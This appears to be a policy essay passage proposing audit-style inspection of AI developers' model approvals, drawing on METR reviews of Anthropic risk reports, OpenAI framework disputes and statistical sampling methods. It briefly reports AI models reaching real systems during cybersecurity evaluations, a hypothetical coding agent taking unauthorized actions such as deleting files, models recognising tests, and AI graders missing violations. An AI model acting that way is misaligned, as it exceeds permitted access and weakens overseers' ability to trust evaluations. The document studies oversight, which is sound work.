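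Approving a model because it is no more capable than an approved one is sensible, since a less capable model that behaves similarly should be no more dangerous. But insufficient evidence for one approval can undermine later ones. Suppose a developer approves a model on insufficient evidence and then approves three more because they are no more capable. All four approvals are unsupported, even if the last three comparisons are flawless. An inspector who selected only the fourth would have to trace it back to the first to find the gap.

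Anthropic sometimes corrects its published conclusions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company discovered the filters were missing and revised a verdict from its February report. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, but believed its arguments still probably justified calling the risk very low. Such corrections are the closest thing AI developers have to restatements, and in both cases a low number could mean that there were few errors or that little was done to find them.

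Anthropic also had one of its own models review the misalignment assessment for its August *Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web reports that the reviewer was an instance of Claude Mythos 5 with access to internal messages, documents and code. That access may have helped it find things a human reviewer would miss, but Mythos 5 was also one of the main models under assessment, so it was partly reviewing itself.

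### What METR's reviews found

METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has done the most detailed published reviews of a developer's safety arguments. For its first review of an Anthropic report, in October 2025, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and written answers, and it interviewed key employees. METR later reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

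METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February Risk Report came closest to an audit finding. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as negative answers. METR also objected that the argument left out the danger that AI could speed up AI research considerably before fully automating it.

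METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the Risk Report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. By METR's account, Anthropic's conclusion was correct but unsupported, which in an audit would be a Part I.A finding. But METR was reviewing a section of the Risk Report, so its verdict doesn't establish what evidence the approver had on file when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

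METR also handled changes more openly than the PCAOB, whose drafts stay secret. METR expected Anthropic to amend the report after receiving its criticism, so it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also describes the non-public evidence METR used, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

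METR's access varies greatly, even between sections of the same report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. For the section on automated research, METR staff had access to internal data and researchers for about 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. These dates appear in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's text.

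The longer review led to a disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further, saying that on her reading of the evidence and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

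The measurement is too imprecise to show easily whether a model has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz gives METR's central estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The unofficial summary of the policy also sets the threshold at a doubling, or two years of progress in one, though Anthropic updated the threshold in August. If the threshold is near a doubling, the true rate could be well below or well above it. The approver then has to decide what to do without knowing which side of the threshold the model is on, and a reviewer has to decide whether that choice was reasonable.

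The public can't check METR's judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details could help other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His concern is reasonable, and PCAOB inspectors also see evidence that the public never does. But the PCAOB decides what to publish, within limits set by law, whereas Anthropic decided what METR could publish about Anthropic.

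METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from their internal use of AI. All four companies took part voluntarily. METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

### What turned up when Anthropic prepared files for METR

Preparing for an outside review can expose gaps in a company's own checks. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations for cases where Claude had reached real systems, and disclosed three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

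The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Anthropic therefore had relevant evidence in its records before the release, but nobody recognized it until six months afterwards, so whoever approved the release didn't know about the incident. The incident doesn't show that the model was unsafe to release, because the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

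Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. It was much more thorough than the first search, but Anthropic again relied on one of its own models to judge its models' conduct. Without a second check by people or an unrelated system, it is hard to know how many cases Claude would miss.

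### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting third-party evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. McCandlish says METR's 11-week assessment began before Anthropic's commitment and is separate from it. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the new arrangement to give evaluators different terms from those they themselves worked under.

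An evaluator inside the company could see the evidence as staff produce it and object before anyone signs, which PCAOB inspectors can't do. But the evaluator would depend on the company for access and might grow close to the people whose work they judge. How well this works depends largely on whether evaluators may publish their disagreements and whether they can see the approval file itself or only the models and data.

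### Approvals that outsiders have challenged

OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex prompted a dispute over what an approval has to show. In February 2026, OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity and applied the associated safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's safety framework required protections against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release (Fortune, 2026). If so, OpenAI might have broken SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

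OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. According to Fortune, OpenAI said those extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. The company acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the model's system card.

OpenAI's reading may be right, but a weakness in the arrangement is that OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it, and published its interpretation in the document that reported compliance. An audit firm can take such a dispute to the SEC. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and could take the question to court, but that is a slow way to learn whether one approval had enough support.

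Critics raised a similar question in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that, on their reading, a model OpenAI was using internally had met the criteria for Critical. OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating in September, after gathering more evidence. The September rating doesn't settle whether the critics were right about July, which would require the July file, because a model can cross a threshold before its developer has enough evidence to say so.

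### What laws and the White House accord add

Europe has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to source code. The Commission can order a model off the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to give the AI Office a report justifying the release of each model with systemic risk.

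The AI Office could therefore examine a finished approval in some depth. But the Act gives it these powers to check compliance and investigate risks case by case, and does not require it to sample approvals or publish how many were unsupported.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. These audits will be more useful if the auditor has to judge whether the evidence justified the approval, which could reveal what METR found in May. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own policy could pass an approval with weak evidence if the policy required little.

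Two California bills address who checks AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and developers that earned a certificate would have received some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct and record-keeping. Both resemble the PCAOB's work of registering firms and setting standards, but neither draft created a program to inspect a sample of past approvals.

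On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor checking internal controls could find that a company always holds the right meetings and collects the right signatures, but still not know whether a particular signature was backed by enough evidence.

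Federal law could also displace some state rules. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would override significant parts of state law and add some federal requirements. A similar law, if passed, could determine whether state audits ever produce results.

The table places the existing and planned checks on a scale, from testing a model to inspecting a finished approval.

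| Check | What outsiders examine | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Astra | The model's behavior | Testing the model |
| METR's reviews of Risk Reports | The written argument and some internal evidence | Reviewing the argument |
| METR's 11-week assessment | Internal data, forecasts and interviews | Reviewing the argument and much of the evidence |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal evidence, on terms still developing | Possibly all three |
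| Watchdog complaints | Published documents | After the fact, without the file |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models on demand | After the fact if it chooses, one case at a time |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Depends on the auditor's task | Possibly after the fact |
| White House accord | Internal controls | Reviewing the process |

### Why no one can calculate the rate yet

METR's reviews can't substitute for a deficiency rate. They cover a handful of reports from developers that agreed to take part, and a report may cover several models or only one kind of risk. METR also aimed to judge whether the risk was low and the argument sound, which is related to, but not the same as, whether the signer had enough evidence when signing.

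The number of approvals is missing too. Anyone can count public releases, but developers also approve models for internal use, sometimes months before release, and don't publish a complete list of those approvals. Internal use matters because the attack on Hugging Face came from models running inside OpenAI's own research.

Suppose a developer approves 20 models in a year, for release or internal use, and outsiders examine the file for one approval and find it unsupported. The share of unsupported approvals that year is between 5% and 100%. If they find the file sound instead, the share is between 0% and 95%. The Big Four's 8% rate would not narrow either range, because it describes different work under different rules.

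## How an inspection of AI deployment approvals could work

A regulator could inspect AI deployment approvals much as the PCAOB inspects audits. It would pick finished approvals without warning, check whether the approval file supported the decision on the day someone signed it, hear the developer's reply and publish the share of approvals that lacked sufficient evidence. The inspectors would have to work faster than the PCAOB's and repeat some of the tests themselves. They would also have far fewer decisions to count, so even if they found no problems at one developer for a year, there could still be a lot of doubt about how often its approvals lack sufficient evidence.

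| Part of the scheme | What the PCAOB does | What would change for AI approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Defines sufficient appropriate evidence | Adds rules on tests, automated graders and limits set in advance |
| File | Lets the auditor complete it within 14 days | Closes at signature |
| Selection | Mostly by risk, some at random | Every major release, plus a random sample of internal approvals |
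| Checking | Reads workpapers and interviews staff | Also reruns chosen tests |
| Reply | Comment form, then 30 days to answer a draft report | Shorter deadlines and a published count of dropped comments |
| Findings | Lists unsupported opinions and notes some that proved wrong | Gives separate verdicts on support and correctness |
| Rate | Combines all types of selection | Reports random picks separately, with an upper limit on the true rate |
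| Consequences | Repair, sometimes followed by a disciplinary case | A repair deadline, with restrictions if the developer misses it |

### A standard for sufficient evidence

The PCAOB's basic definition would need little change, because an approver also needs enough evidence of good enough quality. The detailed rules would be harder to set, because no universally accepted and sufficiently specific criteria exist, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed published proposal for outside audits of AI developers. Critics can fairly ask how an inspector could call an approval unsupported before experts agree on what evidence it needs.

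Inspectors can recognize some failures without deciding how much risk is acceptable. A developer may have tested one version of a model and released another. It may have counted missing survey answers as favorable ones, as METR found Anthropic had done. A first standard could consist mostly of rules against mistakes like these. The PCAOB also began with an imperfect standard, which it borrowed from the audit profession.

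The standard could also require a developer to write down its limit before testing, such as no more than one unauthorized action in 500 tasks. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. If inspectors think a developer has chosen a lenient limit, they should say so, but they should not count it in the deficiency rate until the standard has a rule about how strict limits must be.

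*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework. It treats whether the framework is good enough as a separate question. An inspection of the evidence would go further than these reviews, because a developer can follow every step of a weak framework and still have little reason to think its model is safe.

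They also warn that reviewing vague commitments can turn into box-ticking, and suggest translating each commitment into specific controls. Their sample checklist has five yes-or-no controls for keeping a safety case accurate after release, such as naming two people to monitor it and holding a meeting after each release. A company could pass all five even if its safety case was wrong. Inspectors can use such a list to orient themselves, but they need to check the important claims directly.

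### A file that closes at signature

Auditors get 14 days to assemble their files. An AI developer's records are already digital, so it could close the approval file the moment the approver signs. The file should include:

- the exact model version, its standing instructions and the safeguards it will run with
- the settings of every test, including the tools the model had and how many attempts it got
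- all transcripts, including those from runs the team abandoned
- the version and instructions of any AI system that graded the results
- the argument linking the results to the decision
- objections from staff and the approver's answers

The developer would then compute a cryptographic hash of the file and send it to the inspectors. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, and it reveals nothing useful about the model. If inspectors later select that approval for inspection, they can recompute the hash to confirm that they have the original file. The developer could add material afterwards, but only in a separate, dated section.

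A matching hash doesn't prove that the file was complete. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's computing records with the work it has declared, sampling logs at random, and protecting whistleblowers. A large block of computing time with no matching test would give inspectors a reason to ask what the developer ran. The developer should also register every approval, for release or internal use, and every refusal, so inspectors have a full list to sample from.

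Requiring staff to record objections could discourage them from raising any. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation among the reasons employees withhold information from reviewers. At Boeing, some employees represented the federal aviation regulator in certifying the company's aircraft. Brundage and colleagues report that in surveys that emerged after two 737 MAX crashes, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Inspectors should therefore interview a few people privately about each approval and ask whether they had objections that are missing from the file.

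### Selection and repeated tests

KPMG could exploit its stolen list because it still had time to work on the audits that inspectors had chosen. Inspectors of AI approvals could avoid this by making their random picks only after a file has closed, so that no list exists while the file can still be changed. Developers would know that every major release faces inspection, so inspectors should also wait until the file closes to choose which claims to examine.

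Inspectors of AI approvals can often rerun a stored model on the same test, whereas PCAOB inspectors can't go back and count the goods that were in a warehouse a year ago. Repeating a test with the original settings shows whether the recorded result was genuine. Repeating it with new questions can show whether the model did well only because it had seen the original questions or recognized the test. AI outputs vary from run to run, so inspectors would have to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a failure to reproduce the result.

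Brundage and colleagues include this kind of repetition in the second of their four assurance levels. They expected that level to become practical in early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting developers' secrets and standardizing methods. It can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but it can't rule out sophisticated fraud.

If a new test shows that a model is dangerous, the approval was probably wrong, but inspectors should call it unsupported only if the approver should have required better evidence at the time. Likewise, a good result from a new test can't make up for evidence that was missing when the approval was signed.

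### When AI systems produce the evidence

An inspector who reads only an AI-written summary of AI-graded tests is much like an auditor who accepts a manager's word. Audit regulators haven't solved this problem either. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that Christina Ho, a PCAOB member, said audit firms needed clear guidance on validating AI models and documenting their use.

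The inspector's main task would be to test the process that produced the evidence, because nobody can read millions of transcripts. People should read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI grader passed, because its most dangerous mistakes are the bad results it let through. Inspectors should also trace some bad results from the transcripts to the summary to check that they were reported, much as auditors start from shipping records to find sales missing from the ledger.

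A second AI grader from another developer can search more transcripts than people can. But two models may miss the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The same caution applies to any AI system the inspectors use.

### One invented approval from file to finding

Suppose a developer approves a coding agent that works for hours on customers' computers. Before testing, the developer set a limit of one unauthorized action per 500 tasks. Deleting a file the user wanted to keep would count as one. The agent carries out 10,000 simulated tasks, and another of the developer's models grades the transcripts. The grading model flags four unauthorized actions, well below the 20 allowed.

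An engineer objects that nobody has compared this grader's decisions with human ones. The approver replies that the grader worked well for the previous agent, and signs the approval. The developer closes the file and sends its hash to the inspectors, who pick the approval at random five days later.

The hash matches. People then read 600 randomly chosen transcripts from the 9,996 that the grader passed and find unauthorized actions in three. That suggests the grader missed about 50, for a total of about 54. The 95% range for the total, using the Wilson formula, is roughly 21 to 150, entirely above the limit of 20. The inspectors send the developer a comment form proposing two findings: that the approval was unsupported because nobody had checked the grader on this agent, and that it was wrong because the agent exceeded the limit.

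The developer replies that the user had allowed the deletion in one of the three cases, and points to a log in the file that proves it. The inspectors agree, which leaves two missed cases in 600. The estimated total falls to about 37, and the range becomes 13 to 125. The limit now lies inside the range, so the inspectors drop the finding that the approval was wrong.

They keep the other finding because the grader's count was the only evidence that the agent met the limit, and the approver knew about the gap. The developer also argues that customers have reported no incidents. That may help show that the approval was correct, but the approver didn't have that information when signing.

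To repair the approval, the developer has people read all the transcripts, which takes about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. The finding that the approval was unsupported stands regardless of the result. If they find 15 unauthorized actions, the approval was still correct. If they find 31, it was also wrong, and the developer must fix or restrict the agent.

### What a few approvals can show

Suppose inspectors examine 12 randomly chosen approvals and find none unsupported. The true rate could still be high. If p is the true rate and n the number inspected, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that 12 clean results leave plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

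p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 approvals, that is about 22%. (The Wilson interval for Deloitte's 12 clean random picks reached 24% because it is two-sided, while this formula gives only an upper limit.)

| Clean approvals, chosen at random | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

To show that the rate of unsupported approvals is below 5%, inspectors need to check 59 approvals and find none unsupported. If they find one, they need to check 93 in total.

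The formula assumes that the inspected approvals are a small sample from a very large number, but a developer may make only a few dozen a year. Suppose it makes six major releases and 60 internal approvals. Inspectors examine 26 approvals, made up of all six releases and a random 20 of the internal approvals, and find none that are unsupported. If seven of the 60 internal approvals were unsupported, the inspectors would miss all seven less than 5% of the time. They can therefore be 95% confident that at most six of the year's 66 approvals (9%) were unsupported.

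Pooling approvals across developers would also help. If six developers make 20 approvals each, checking 47 at random and finding no deficiencies would be enough to show that the group's deficiency rate is below 5%. But a pooled rate can hide large differences between developers, as the Big Four's combined rate hid large differences between those firms.

Inspectors could also try to get more from each file. Suppose each contains 40 important claims, and inspectors check ten claims in each of 12 files. If all 120 hold up and claims fail independently, the failure rate for claims is probably below 2.5%. But one bad grader can undermine many claims at once. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the sample:

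effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of claims checked, m is the number checked per file, and ρ measures how strongly claims in the same file fail together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| ρ | Effective number of claims | Highest plausible failure rate for claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 63 | 4.6% |
| 0.3 | 32 | 9% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

If the claims in a file either all pass or all fail, checking ten of them gives no more information about the failure rate than checking one. A low failure rate for claims also doesn't guarantee a low failure rate for approvals. If each of 40 claims had an independent 2.5% chance of failing, about 64% of files would contain at least one failed claim, though not every failed claim would leave the approval unsupported.

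It is best to inspect every major release first, because this leaves no sampling error for the models most people use. A random sample should come next, to cover the internal decisions that the public never sees. Checking several claims per file helps inspectors learn which kinds of evidence fail, but it adds few independent cases for estimating the rate.

Approvals that rely on earlier ones can also fail together. The regulator should count each of them as unsupported but state that they had one cause. Otherwise, readers might think the developer had made several separate mistakes.

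### Planted defects

These limits assume that inspectors catch every unsupported approval. To find out how many they miss, the regulator could plant defects and count how many the inspectors find.

A small separate team would copy old approval files, with the developers' consent, and add one serious defect to each copy. It might swap in results from an earlier model, remove the transcripts of a failed run or delete an engineer's objection. The copies would go into the inspectors' normal workload. The team would step in before a planted defect could reach a comment form or the published rate.

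Suppose inspectors catch the planted defect in 14 of 20 files, or 70%. If they also find six unsupported approvals among the real files, the true number is probably about nine. With only 20 planted defects, the catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%, so the true number could be from seven to 12. These estimates assume that all six findings are correct.

Clean results are also weaker evidence when inspectors miss defects. If inspectors catch 70% of unsupported approvals, 12 clean results are consistent with a true rate of up to 32%, compared with 22% if they catch all of them. With the 70% catch rate, showing that the true rate is below 5% takes 85 clean results instead of 59.

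Planted defects may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the inspectors look better than they are. The planting team could reduce this problem by copying failures that inspectors had missed and that were discovered only after an incident. It should also change the types of defect often, or inspectors will learn to look for the planted ones. A developer can test an AI grader the same way, by mixing transcripts with known violations into a test and recording how many the grader flags.

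### Finishing before the model is replaced

The finding on the pump-maker's audit appeared 18 months after the auditor signed its opinion in February 2025. A company's accounts for a past year don't change in that time unless someone corrects them, but AI models are replaced much sooner. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If AI inspections took as long as the PCAOB's, most findings would concern models that few people still used.

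Inspectors might aim to choose an approval within a week of signature, send any comment form by day 30, allow ten days for the reply and publish by day 60. This schedule is tight, since Brundage and colleagues expect even their lowest level of audit to take a few weeks to a few months, and METR spent 11 weeks on one part of Anthropic's risk reporting. Inspectors could meet the deadline only by examining a few important claims in each file, which is also how the PCAOB works.

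A finding can stay useful after the model is no longer in use, because the developer may use the same grader or test questions for the next release. The finding should therefore list every later approval that relies on the same evidence, and the developer would have to repair those approvals too.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions should state the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change. An approval could work the same way. If the developer removes a safeguard or gives the model new tools, the developer would need a new approval. Brundage and colleagues note that experts don't yet agree on how large a change should trigger another review, so each file should define this in advance.

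For the most dangerous models, 60 days may be too long to wait. Homewood and colleagues consider reviews triggered by a planned release, which happen when the risk is highest but may delay the launch. Inspectors who clear a model before release share responsibility for the decision and have a reason to defend it later, so a different team should do any inspection after the release.

### What should follow a finding

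BF Borgers kept signing opinions despite years of very poor inspection results, so publishing results won't always change a developer's behavior. Homewood and colleagues describe three responses to a failed review: carry on as before, delay certain actions until the company fixes key problems, or delay them until it fixes everything. The second suits this scheme best. A developer might get 30 days to supply the missing evidence. If it missed the deadline, it would have to stop adding customers or switch off the affected functions.

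Withdrawing every model with an unsupported approval would be too harsh, because many of those models may be safe. Inspectors might also hesitate to report a finding if they knew it would shut down a product. Withdrawal makes more sense when inspectors have good evidence that the approval was wrong and the possible harm is severe.

The regulator should name the developer and publish each finding with a short explanation, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. It should also publish how many proposed findings it dropped after the developer replied, so that readers can spot a more lenient review. Whenever the standard changes, the regulator should grade some files under both the old and new versions.

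### Who would do the inspecting

Proposals for a PCAOB for AI date back to at least 2022. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that the PCAOB's experience supports creating a board to oversee AI auditors, and that a regulator or a central fund might choose or pay those auditors. NTIA, a technology policy agency in the US Commerce Department, collected similar suggestions from the public. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) recommends that private auditors check a developer's governance and security under public oversight.

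Most of these proposals would regulate auditors. Under the scheme in this section, a regulator would inspect developers directly, because they sign their own approvals and few have an outside auditor to inspect.

| Proposal | Who checks the developer | What they judge | Who checks the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Independent auditors | The company's safety claims and practices | A PCAOB-style nonprofit |
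| Homewood and colleagues | A reviewer the company hires | Whether the company follows its own framework | No dedicated body |
| Draft federal bill of June 2026 | Licensed verification organizations | Compliance with the law and adequacy | A federal AI center |
| Direct inspection | Inspectors from a public body | Whether the file supported the approval | A separate team that plants defects |

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the June draft would require large developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations". The revised July bill would require independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

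An article in Fortune (2026) welcomes the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, partly because it would create a market for independent checks. An opinion piece in Accounting Today objects that the entire bill is designed to respond to problems only after someone discovers them. Random inspection of approvals would partly meet this objection, since it can expose weak evidence before anything goes wrong.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary version, in which developers who take part receive a trusted label and more legal certainty. This might bring developers in sooner than a law would. But it couldn't reliably measure how often approvals across the industry lack sufficient evidence, because developers with weak evidence could stay out.

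An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge a developer's safety. Insurers would have a strong reason to detect wrong approvals that lead to expensive claims, but less reason to care about an unsupported approval that happened to be right, or about a catastrophe too large for them to pay for. Brundage and colleagues think insurers would need audit results to set their prices, so insurance and inspection could work together.

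Industry can capture a public body too. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) discusses proposals for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers. It warns that public representatives can drift toward industry's priorities even when they hold a majority on the board. Brundage and colleagues suggest diverse funding and significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Fixed budgets would also help, as would publishing the results of planted-defect tests so that outsiders could see whether inspectors had stopped catching problems.

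Finding enough inspectors will be difficult. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four high on experience with compliance reviews but low on AI expertise, and give AI evaluation firms the opposite ratings. They suggest combining the two. In their cheapest option, a Big Four firm works alone and reads documents such as organization charts and board minutes, but this review could not establish whether a safety test was sound. Brundage and colleagues would train academic researchers and let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks but not lead audits.

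Developers could do some of the inspection themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes internal auditors who report to the board and have deeper and more continuous access than most outsiders. These auditors could check every approval, and public inspectors could recheck a random sample to see how much the auditors missed.

The cost looks manageable. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, the 26 inspections in the earlier example would cost one developer about $8 million to $16 million a year. For comparison, the PCAOB's 2026 budget equals about $460,000 per audit it inspected in 2025, though the budget also pays for its other work.

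Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle than cost. CFR points out that inspecting an advanced AI model might produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever done. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Inspectors could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment, with a record of every file they open. Secure computing environments that protect both the model and the inspectors' test questions would help too, but Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried these only on small systems not in commercial use.
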